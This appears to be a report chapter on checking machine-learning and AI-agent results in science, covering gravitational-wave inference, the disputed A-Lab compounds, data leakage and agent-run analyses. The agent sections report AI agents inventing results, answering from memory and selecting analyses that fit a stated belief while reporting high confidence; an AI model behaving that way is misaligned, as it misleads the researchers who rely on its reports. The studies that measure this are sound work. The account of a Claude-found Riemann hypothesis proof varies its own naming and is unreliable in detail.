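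When two black holes merge, detectors on Earth record a faint gravitational wave. Astronomers want the posterior distribution of the black holes' masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. For any set of values θ, they can compute the expected signal h(θ) and compare it with the data d. If the noise is Gaussian and steady, the likelihood is

p(d|θ) ∝ exp(−½ × sum over frequencies of |d − h(θ)|²/noise variance)

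Evaluating this for one set of values is straightforward. Finding the sets that fit is difficult, and conventional programs try a very large number of candidates to do it.

DINGO is a network that learns from simulated signals to propose plausible sets directly. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) adds a check called importance sampling. For each proposed set θ, a program divides the likelihood times the prior by the probability q with which the network proposed it:

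w = p(d|θ) p(θ) / q(θ|d)

Proposals that the network made too often get small weights and those it made too rarely get large ones.

Suppose only two masses are possible, 30 and 35 solar masses, and they are equally probable given the data, but the network gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Out of 1,000 proposals, 800 are for 30 solar masses, each with a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and 200 are for 35 solar masses, each with a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weights in each group add up to 500, so the weighted result is the correct 50:50.

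The correction has a price, because a few heavily weighted proposals carry less information than many equal ones. The effective sample size measures this:

N_eff = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Here the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640, so the sample efficiency is 64%. If the network had given the second mass a probability of only 0.1%, we would expect one proposal with a weight of 500 and 999 with a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size would then be about 4, because one proposal would carry about half the total weight. *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) requires an effective sample size of about 500 or more to avoid this.

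A low efficiency can also reveal unfamiliar or corrupted data. When the method's developers deliberately altered signals to mislead the network, the efficiency fell to about 0.01%. At that rate, 500 effective samples would require five million proposals. An efficiency a little below 1% is less serious, according to *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025), because more computing can make up for it. The newer version of DINGO described in that paper delivers first results within five seconds and the full sample set in five to ten minutes.

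### When the check fails

In the example with 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 proposals has the second mass. All the weights are then equal and the efficiency is 100%, although half of the posterior is missing. The astronomer cannot tell that the weights are too small on average, because the likelihood times the prior gives the posterior only up to an unknown constant. The effective sample size therefore measures how well the network covers the regions it proposed, and cannot detect a region it never proposed. DINGO's training makes such gaps less likely, because it heavily penalises a network that gives a low probability to the true values. Astronomers can also check the results for some events against those from a conventional program.

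The likelihood can also be wrong. DINGO trains on signals in stationary Gaussian noise (*Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources*, 2025), and the likelihood above assumes the same kind of noise. Real detectors also produce glitches, which are short bursts of noise. If a glitch overlaps a signal and looks like part of it, the likelihood may favour the wrong masses, and the weights will then move the network's answer towards them. The efficiency may be low, which would alert the astronomer, but it may not be. An error in the computed signal h(θ) can have the same effect. Importance sampling makes the network's answer match the likelihood, and a conventional analysis with the same likelihood would go wrong in the same way.

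### Measurements without a calculation to check against

DINGO follows a general design in which the network proposes an answer and a trusted calculation corrects or rejects it. The program could also accept each proposal with a probability proportional to its weight, rather than keeping and weighting them all. In the first example, it would keep a quarter of the 800 proposals with 30 solar masses and all 200 with 35, leaving 200 of each. Neither version requires knowing how the network arrived at its proposals. A poor network wastes computing time, but it does not bias the result as long as its proposals cover every plausible answer.

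The design works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If the trusted calculation is slow, analysts can still run it on a random sample. ALICE is studying a network that simulates one of its detectors about a million times faster than Geant4, the standard program. Giacalone reports that the distributions of deposited energy from the network and Geant4 agree. Running Geant4 on a small share of the simulated collisions would show whether they still agree under new conditions, though a small sample could miss a rare error.

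For some measurements, the calculation covers only part of the answer. An MRI program can check whether an image reproduces the recorded frequencies, but not whether the part of the image in the null space is correct. The off-shell Higgs analysis has a simulator but no formula for the probability of a given collision, which is why ATLAS needed networks.

No such calculation exists for many of the measurements in this report. Nobody can write down the probability of a photograph given the diameter of a pore, because that probability depends on the lamp, the lens and every scratch on the metal. The same is true of blood pressure estimated from a wristband and of labels such as "forest" or "diseased cell".

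A laboratory with such a measurement has to rely instead on reference measurements of a random sample. Like a control sample, these give an average correction with an uncertainty, but they do not check each result the way the likelihood checks each of DINGO's proposals.

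## Reported failures and surveys of errors in published work

In November 2023, *Nature* published a paper reporting that a robotic laboratory in California had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. The laboratory used neural networks to judge from X-ray measurements which attempts had worked. Within weeks, chemists who had checked the published measurements argued that none of the compounds was new.

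### How the A-Lab read its X-ray patterns

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, was the first report from the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The team chose 58 compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or nearly so, but that did not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of known compounds. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them, ground the product to a powder and measured it by X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. The resulting pattern of peaks can be used to identify a compound, and a mixture of compounds gives the sum of their patterns.

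The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) describes two learned systems that analysed the patterns. One, a convolutional network, compared each pattern with those of candidate compounds. The target had no measured pattern, so the team simulated one from its calculated structure. To train the network, they made 200 variations of each candidate's pattern, with distortions such as strain and stray peaks. The A-Lab ran the network 100 times on each measured pattern, using dropout sampling. It took the most frequent answer as the result and the share of runs that gave this answer as the confidence.

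The second system carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. It also gave the proportion of each compound in the powder.

The 100 runs can reveal uncertainty about which candidate on the list is correct. But if the true compound is not on the list, all 100 may return the same near match, just as all members of an ensemble can make the same mistake.

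### A missing peak at 21 degrees

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media soon after publication, according to Chemistry World (2024). He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a full re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which examined 43 compounds. The robots alone had made 41 of them, and staff had made the other two by regrinding and reheating the powder.

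Their main objection was that many of the targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random instead of each having its own. The Materials Project, the database that supplied the targets, contains only ordered structures.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help, shows how X-rays can distinguish the predicted ordered crystal from a random mixture of the same ions. In the predicted crystal, layers with one nickel and one magnesium ion per repeating unit alternate with layers of two magnesium ions. The oxygen is the same in both layers. An ion scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons, which is 26 for nickel here and 10 for magnesium, so the metal ions in alternate layers have 36 and 20 electrons. At an angle of about 21°, reflections from neighbouring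 layers are exactly out of step, but they are unequal and cancel only partly, leaving a peak. In a random mixture, every layer averages 28 electrons, so the reflections cancel and there is no peak, as in the A-Lab's pattern.

The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms (Å, tenths of a nanometre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, and the A-Lab's structure file gave 4.203 Å. Linear interpolation between the two oxides gives about 26% nickel, close to the 25% the formula requires. The powder therefore had the right ingredients, but chemists had already studied such mixtures for years.

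Diffraction sometimes cannot distinguish a new ordered compound from a known disordered one. One target combined lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. Its tin and antimony ions have 46 electrons each, so the ordered and disordered crystals give almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measurement with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide, and they argue that a claim of discovery must first rule out such explanations. This compound and four similar ones are related to the pigment Naples yellow.

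### Which checks would have caught the errors

The A-Lab classed 36 of the 43 compounds as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of them. The last column of the table gives the check we think would have caught each kind.

| Error | Compounds affected | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very poorly, often missing strong peaks | 18 | Plot measured minus calculated values, and reject any fit that leaves a large peak unexplained |
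| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Define the target structure before the measurement and record a hash of its file |
| Nothing shows that the crystal is ordered | 24 | Fit the disordered structure to the same data, and test beforehand whether the instrument can distinguish the two |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 | Search an up-to-date database, since no measurement can establish novelty |

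A very simple check beforehand can show whether an instrument is able to distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one. For one compound of magnesium, vanadium, copper and oxygen, the main difference between the two diffraction patterns is a peak at 9.3°. The A-Lab's scans started at 10°, so they could not have recorded that peak.

The automated refinement tried to minimise the total difference between the calculated and measured patterns, but this total can be small even when the model misses the important peak. A peak half a degree wide takes up about 0.6% of a scan from 10° to 100°, so missing it hardly affects the total, just as a missing spot hardly affects the score of a denoised image. Leeman and colleagues conclude that no goodness-of-fit value alone can show that a model is even approximately right.

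A small check would probably have revealed a problem. If an expert on disorder had re-examined five of the 36 compounds, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the 24 without evidence of order would have been 99.8%.

All 24 errors stem from treating structures as ordered without testing for disorder. Because the errors are not independent, their count gives little evidence of how often a laboratory with different targets would go wrong. Leeman and colleagues examined only the compounds that the A-Lab had reported as made, not the 15 reported failures, so they found false successes but could not measure how often the networks missed a compound that was present.

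### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but he said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also provided new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. Such evidence can rule out a wrong element or proportion, but it cannot resolve the objection about disorder, because the known disordered compound can contain the same ingredients in the same proportions.

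By January 2026, about two years after the paper, *Nature* had published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. The title now has "inorganic" instead of "novel". The team had also refined all the patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed this work. The number of compounds changed in two steps:

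1. The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. This left 40 successes among 57 targets.
2. For four of the 40, the X-ray pattern could not distinguish the target from other known compounds. This left 36 successes, or 63%.

These 36 are not the same as the 36 in the re-analysis, which included Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two compounds made with human help. The copy of the paper in PubMed Central, a public archive, still has the old summary line about 41 novel compounds.

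Leeman and colleagues accepted only three of the 58 targets (5%) as made, and all three were already in the literature. Much of the gap between 5% and 63% comes from different definitions of success. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the product is an ordered or partly disordered version of it, whereas Leeman's team requires the predicted order. The two teams were therefore measuring different quantities (measurands). The stricter definition is the right one for the claim of discovery, because often only order distinguished a target from a known compound. The broader definition is reasonable for testing whether robots can find a working recipe.

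The four inconclusive compounds also show why a third label is useful besides "made" and "not made". The network's confidence could have identified such cases only if its candidates had included the known compounds with similar patterns.

Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Checking every result by hand is hardly possible at that speed, which makes checking a random sample more useful.

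### Ten thousand channels of noise

Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ had to be excluded because success with it could not show how the system handles an unfamiliar compound. This is a simple case of data leakage, in which information that should be available only for testing reaches the model during its development. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage more broadly, as a false relationship between the inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship is absent from new data, so the model performs worse on new data than in the test.

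Leakage can occur even when no test case is in the training set. Suppose an engineer has 20 metal parts, some of which later cracked, and an instrument with 10,000 channels that each read "high" or "low" at random. The engineer looks for channels in which "high" goes with cracking. Each channel has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching at least 18 of the 20 parts, so we expect about two to do so. The engineer keeps one of these, then divides the parts into ten for training and ten for testing. The rule "high means cracked" gets about nine of the ten test parts right, even though the channel's readings are random.

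The mistake was to choose the channel using all 20 parts. If the engineer had first split them into ten training parts and ten test parts, about ten channels would have matched all the training parts. But each would have been right on only about half of the test parts, and the engineer would have noticed that something was wrong.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups. In the first group, the training and test data are not properly separated, as with the noisy channels or duplicate records. In the second, the inputs include information that reveals the answer. In one study, the inputs to a model that predicted high blood pressure included whether each patient took drugs for it. In the third, the test data differ from the cases that the claim is about. For example, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but tested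 the model on other images of patients in the training data. Photographs of the same weld in both the training and test sets would cause the same problem.

The third group also includes test samples from a single hospital or region, which earlier writers did not call leakage. This broad definition can increase the number of papers counted as affected.

### Civil wars and an old regression

Kapoor and Narayanan also tested how much leakage can change a conclusion. They examined predictions of civil war from data such as national income and poverty rates. Some political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests (large collections of decision trees), predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

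A search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only these four reported an advantage for complex models. The usual score in this field is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. Correcting the leakage reduced the complex model's advantage in AUC from 0.14 to 0.01 in one paper and eliminated it in the other three.

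The four errors were not all independent. One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and two later papers repeated the error by reusing that dataset. The fourth paper used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Leakage also raised the scores of logistic regression, but it raised those of the complex models more.

Nine of the 12 papers compared models without reporting uncertainty or a significance test. One of the nine, which was not among the four with leakage, reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for this AUC, too wide to show that the paper's model was better than the models it was compared with.

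The re-analysis is strong evidence about those four papers because it used their data and code. It does not show that complex models are useless elsewhere, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite work in which machine learning benefited other fields.

To prevent leakage, they propose a form with 21 questions about how the researchers separated their data, why each input is legitimate, and whether the test cases represent those the claim covers. They report that the form would have exposed the leakage in all four papers, though they already knew what to look for. Nobody can verify the answers without the data and code.

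### 648 papers and no overall rate

For the wider survey, Kapoor and Narayanan looked for published reviews that had already found errors in a field's use of machine learning. Fields use different names for the same errors, so a systematic search was difficult, and they call their result a lower bound. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the first version of the study, counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The 2023 version counted 294 papers in 17 fields, from 22 reviews. A Princeton University website with the same title as the first version gives the latest count, from May 2024, of 648 affected papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews and critiques.

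The share of affected papers varies enormously between reviews:

| Field and year of the review | Papers reviewed | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging, 2019 | 17 | 17 |
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 |

Twenty of the 41 entries give both numbers, and together they total 560 affected papers out of 1,014, or 55%. This percentage can't be applied to all scientific papers that use machine learning, because researchers are more likely to review a field when they suspect a problem, and a review that found no errors would not be on the list. The review of law papers alone supplies more than a quarter of the affected papers, and without it the share is 48%.

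Other biases make the count too low. Most of the reviewers read the papers but did not check the code, and according to the Princeton website, none of the errors in the civil war papers could have been found by reading alone. Fields that nobody has reviewed add nothing to the total, however many errors their papers contain. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect the total is a vast underestimate. They also think medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers put more effort into checking one another's work.

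Errors in prominent papers can go unnoticed for years. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer study that *Nature* published in 2020. Researchers had cited it more than 600 times before anyone discovered its data leakage in 2023.

Surveys of good practice cannot replace such checks. Amirian, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery*, gave each of 63 papers one point for every quality it addressed, out of seven that included robustness and transparency. The median score was five. The scores reflect what each paper's researchers appeared to intend, so a paper could earn all seven points and still identify the wrong compound.

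Kapoor and Narayanan's review of 12 civil war papers comes closest to a proper audit, because they examined every paper that met their criteria, whether or not anyone had doubted it. They found leakage in four of the 12 (33%), but if the 12 are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 65%. The result also applies only to papers that shared their data and code. To estimate the rate in another field, reviewers could draw 100 papers at random and rerun each analysis. This would give the share with leakage to within about 10 percentage points, provided they could obtain the data and code for nearly all of the papers.

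## AI agents that carry out the analysis themselves

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and act on their output. A scientist can give it a dataset and a question, and it will choose a method, write the code, run it and interpret the result. In the A-Lab, by contrast, people had decided in advance how the networks would analyse an X-ray pattern.

A trained network with fixed weights is a single function, so a calibration diagram that a laboratory makes in March still describes it in April. But an agent may write a different program in April, even for the same data, and the March calibration would not describe that new program.

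### Ten runs of the same request

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) measured how much results vary when language models carry out the same data analysis. They gave six models 12 years of public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write code that merged the files, identified reappointments, calculated a reappointment rate for each department and year, and fitted a line relating that rate to the number of appointments. They ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words) ten times, for 480 attempts in all.

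Most completed runs found no significant relationship, which agreed with a human analysis of the same records. But the slopes varied in size and sign, and a few runs gave a significant result. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. It came mostly from how the runs prepared the data, for example how they sorted tied records or treated missing department names, and rarely from the regression itself.

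The models in this test wrote their code in one attempt, without seeing the output. An agent that reads its error messages should avoid many of the crashes that Cui and Alexander recorded, but error messages don't show which of two reasonable treatments of a missing name is right.

For a recurring measurement, a laboratory can avoid this variation by having the agent write the program once. The laboratory then validates the program, records a hash of the file and uses it for every later sample, so the measurement model is a fixed function again. An accredited laboratory effectively has to do this, because a new program for each sample would be a software change that needs its own validation. But scientists often ask a research question only once, about one dataset, and the choice of method then remains a source of uncertainty in the answer.

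### Immigration and support for the welfare state

In an earlier study, many human research teams also reached conflicting conclusions when they used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, compared agents with 42 of these teams. They gave 20 agents a short statement of belief in favour of immigration and 20 agents one against it, and instructed all 40 to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds, then chose one to report.

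| Gap between the pro- and anti-immigration groups | Human teams | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on welfare support | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Effect divided by its standard uncertainty | 0.6 | 5.7 |

A gap of 0.028 means that the two groups of human teams differed by 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much support changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants. The agents' estimates differed somewhat less, but the agents reported them with far more statistical confidence.

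In the first round, the two groups of agents got nearly the same results. Their results diverged as they tried further analyses, and the final choice widened the gap. For example, two agents found almost identical negative effects. The anti-immigration agent took its result as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed its result to differences between countries and tried another model.

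An agent's result depended heavily on how it measured immigration. Analyses that used the stock of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative effects, whereas those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Stock and flow are different measurands, so some of the disagreement is about what the question means. This explains only part of it, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed the quantity in advance.

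A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so it is very cheap to repeat an analysis until one run gives the desired result. If only one in five sound analyses supports a claim and the runs are independent, someone who orders ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one that supports it, for about $17.

### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer would probably not notice that the reported analysis had been chosen from 100. An AI reviewer passed 137 (86%) of the 160 reports that Miao and colleagues collected on this and three other questions. People with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 31 of a sample of 40 by majority vote. Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, similar to the methods section of a published paper, with no mention of the other 99. They also agreed with one another only weakly, so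 a pass is only a rough indication that an analysis is sound.

Reading the agent's full log reveals more. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, and told them exactly which quantity to estimate. In pilot runs, some agents had invented their results and others had recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. An AI auditor therefore read the code and output of every run. It rejected a third of them, and the rate depended strongly on the instructions:

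| Instruction to the agent | Runs rejected |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is implausible | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is plausible | 22% |
| Look for analyses that support the hypothesis | 53% |
| Search aggressively for support | 57% |

With neutral instructions, the rate ranged from 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29% for two other models. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so part of that model's advantage may come from the auditor missing mistakes it would also make. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

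The accepted runs still produced different results, which on data from American election surveys differed even in the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instruction than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Rejecting the faulty runs reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

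Bertran and colleagues found that calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible changed the results only modestly, whereas Miao's team found that a stated belief was enough to produce opposing conclusions. The most likely reason is that Miao's agents searched more, since they had to try 100 analyses and pick one, which gave a belief many chances to influence the result. In their first round, the stated belief had almost no effect.

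### Choice of method as an entry in the uncertainty budget

For imperfect models, JCGM advises including uncertainty about the choice of model in the uncertainty budget, and that advice applies here. Miao's team logged every analysis of the immigration question and kept the 4,392 that passed review. The middle 95% of their estimates covered a range 0.040 wide, while the average 95% interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide. If both distributions are roughly normal, the combined width is √(0.040² + 0.014²) = 0.042. Reporting one analysis with its own interval would therefore capture about a third of the total uncertainty. The combined width is slightly too large, because analyses that use different parts of the survey also differ by chance, and the single-analysis interval already includes some of that chance variation.

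To judge how unusual a reported result is among all these analyses, Miao and colleagues define an m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of two shares: analyses with a result at or below the reported one, and analyses with a result at or above it

If 15 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03. Among statistically significant results, 40% of those from the human teams had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of those from the agents. The study presents this difference as a sign of selective reporting by the human teams. Generating all the analyses cost about $100.

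A small m-value shows only that an analysis is unusual, and unusual analyses can be right. Suppose 100 analysts calculate a resistance and 98 of them fail to correct for the leads, an error that the National Physical Laboratory's software made for 14 years. The two correct results then have an m-value of 0.04. When Miao's team generated a second set of analyses with another company's model, the two sets agreed on 93% of the results flagged as extreme. This shows that the method is repeatable, although two models trained on much the same literature may also both follow its usual practices.

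The list of possible analysis choices may also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which compares the two studies, reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from agents' analyses did not fit the fixed list researchers had used to classify them. In one case, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

### Why mathematicians could trust 17 million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof fills about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read, but mathematicians certified it as correct the next day.

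They could do this because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which every step must follow by fixed rules from earlier steps or a few axioms. Given "n is divisible by 4" and "every number divisible by 4 is even", the checking program accepts the conclusion that n is even but rejects the conclusion that n is divisible by 8. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the step or why.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four things that people had to establish:

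1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it.

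Two of the checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists an independent checker that accepted the full proof in 28 minutes. Claude also ran these checks, which does not make them less reliable, because the checker determines the result and anyone can repeat the check.

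Formal proof can check only part of an empirical claim. A proof checker could confirm that a program computes a regression correctly, but not that the thermometer was calibrated, that the people surveyed represent their country, or that no third factor explains a correlation. These premises describe the world and don't follow from any axioms. Even if they are all true, the data usually fit more than one conclusion. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that formal rules can settle a proof, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system to learn what it does.

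The likelihood used to check DINGO's proposals for black-hole masses comes closest to such a checker, but it assumes that the noise and the signal are modelled correctly. For many empirical questions, there is also no agreement on what exactly is being claimed. The agents could not agree on what counts as immigration, whereas mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says without having a proof.

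### Planted effects, reference problems and reruns

Without a checker, a laboratory can still test agents on data whose answer it knows. Miao's team did a simple version of this test by randomly reassigning the immigration figures to remove any real link with welfare attitudes, then giving the data to agents with opposing beliefs. The two groups' results still differed by 0.008, two fifths of the gap on the real data. Since the true effect was zero, the agents must have been finding patterns in noise and selecting those that fit their beliefs.

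A fuller test would also plant effects of known size. For example, a laboratory could prepare 200 shuffled copies of a dataset, add an effect of 0.010 to half of them, and give each copy to a separate agent without revealing whether it contains the effect. If the agents report a significant effect in 18 of the 100 copies with no added effect, the false-positive rate is 18 ± 4% instead of the intended 5%. In the other 100 copies, the laboratory can count how many of the agents' 95% intervals contain 0.010, just as it would for a network's intervals.

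However, shuffling also removes the real connections between immigration and things like national wealth, so an agent that handles those connections badly would still pass. To test how an agent handles them, the laboratory has to plant misleading connections too, and it can plant only those it has thought of. The planted answer should also differ from any published one, because some of Bertran's agents answered from memory.

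Reference problems with independently known answers are more realistic. If the agents made no gross errors on 300 of them, the 3/n rule would put an upper limit of 1% on the gross error rate, provided the problems were a random sample of the laboratory's usual work. Running the agents on all 300 would cost about $500, at $1.68 a run. Most of the expense would come from finding 300 problems with reliable answers. The laboratory would also need a new test whenever the supplier changed the model.

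Rerunning an analysis is far easier than taking new measurements. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the choices the team had left undocumented made little difference. Such reruns are an efficient way to check a published result, but reruns on the same data cannot reveal a faulty instrument, an unrepresentative sample or a mistake that all the agents make. Finding those problems requires new measurements, which still take laboratory time.

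### What 637 scientists reported

Scientists already notice this difference in speed. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the US and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. According to Hall, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

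Nearly nine in ten of those who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Codreanu calls this a "verification tax" in an interview with Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) and does not expect it to disappear completely as models improve.

With 637 answers, the sampling error on the 41% is only about 4 points either way. How the researchers were recruited matters more, because they came from online panels, which may attract heavy AI users.

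Self-reports are a reasonable source for where scientists feel held up, but poor evidence of whether science has slowed down. For example, a group that used to have ten ideas a month and test all ten might now have 20 and test 14. Its backlog would grow by six a month even though it ran 40% more tests. A backlog is also a loss only if it contains good ideas, and Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses.

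A survey also can't show whether people check enough. A scientist who accepts every output unread would report saving a lot of time and spending no time on checking. Usage logs don't rely on scientists' memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. But the logs don't include checks made on paper or at the bench, and a request for revision does not always mean that something was wrong. To measure a bottleneck in checking, experts would have to examine a random sample of AI-assisted results, with a record kept of the hours spent and the errors found.

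### Illusions of understanding and cheap audits

Two years before these surveys, Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned that AI could lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. *AI as a catalyst for transforming scientific research* summarises the three illusions they describe:

- Scientists who model something with AI may overestimate how well they can explain it.
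- They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test.
- They may believe that AI has no point of view, or includes all of them, although it reflects its training data and its developers.

The experiments with agents support the third warning, since one paragraph stating a belief was enough to change the conclusions of reports that looked rigorous. Codreanu's survey provides tentative evidence for the second. Nearly half of the researchers said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also reported broader research agendas in their fields.

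*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a working guide to the proof for human readers. Its second version, dated two days after the announcement, has 265 pages and still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright, although Lean had already verified the whole argument. Mathematicians knew that the result was true before they understood why, and they said so openly. An empirical scientist who accepts an agent's report without understanding it is worse off, because no checker has established that the report is true.

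The same agents could also make science easier to check. Human researchers rarely record the analyses they tried and dropped, but an agent can log every analysis it runs. Kapoor and Narayanan had to rerun other people's code to find the leakage in the civil war papers. Agents could do much of this work for hundreds of papers, if the data and code are available.

Auditing also suits AI better than analysis does, because an error is often hard to find but easy to confirm. If an agent reports that one of a model's inputs gives away the answer, a person can check this in minutes. Suppose agents audit 1,000 papers, of which 100 contain leakage, and they flag 80% of the papers with leakage and 10% of those without it. They would flag 80 papers correctly and 90 wrongly. Publishing that list unchecked would be unfair, but reviewing 170 specific complaints is much less work than reading 1,000 papers.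 The other 20 papers with leakage would remain undetected.

Logs help only if they are complete, because a researcher can run an agent 50 times in private and submit only the log of the run that worked. Bertran's team wants researchers to disclose their exact prompts along with code and data. This is sensible, but it depends on researchers' honesty. A journal can avoid that dependence by rerunning the analysis itself with fresh agents, and at these prices 50 runs would cost about $84.

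### The Centre for AI Measurement

National metrology institutes have begun working on tests for AI systems. In January 2026, Britain's National Physical Laboratory announced that it would lead a government-backed Centre for AI Measurement. It scheduled the official launch for 10 November. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the public contract notice, gives a value of £10.5 million before tax for the four years to March 2030.

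NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists aims that would be familiar to metrologists, including methods for defining what a test measures, quantifying its uncertainty and producing reliable evidence of how systems perform in practice. The Centre will also help companies try out new ways of testing AI and coordinate work across the field. It covers AI in general, including its use in hospitals and self-driving vehicles, and scientific data analysis is only a small part of its remit.

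The Centre asked the public which testing problems it should tackle first, in a call for evidence that closed on 9 October. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that a score on one dataset is not enough for prospective users, who also need to know the test's conditions, its uncertainty and how far it applies elsewhere.

An institute could usefully provide reference data for testing agents. NIST has long provided data sets with certified answers for testing regression programs, and data sets with planted effects could test agents that choose the regression themselves. Unlike NIST, the institute would have to keep the answers secret and replace the data regularly, because published answers can end up in the training data of later models.
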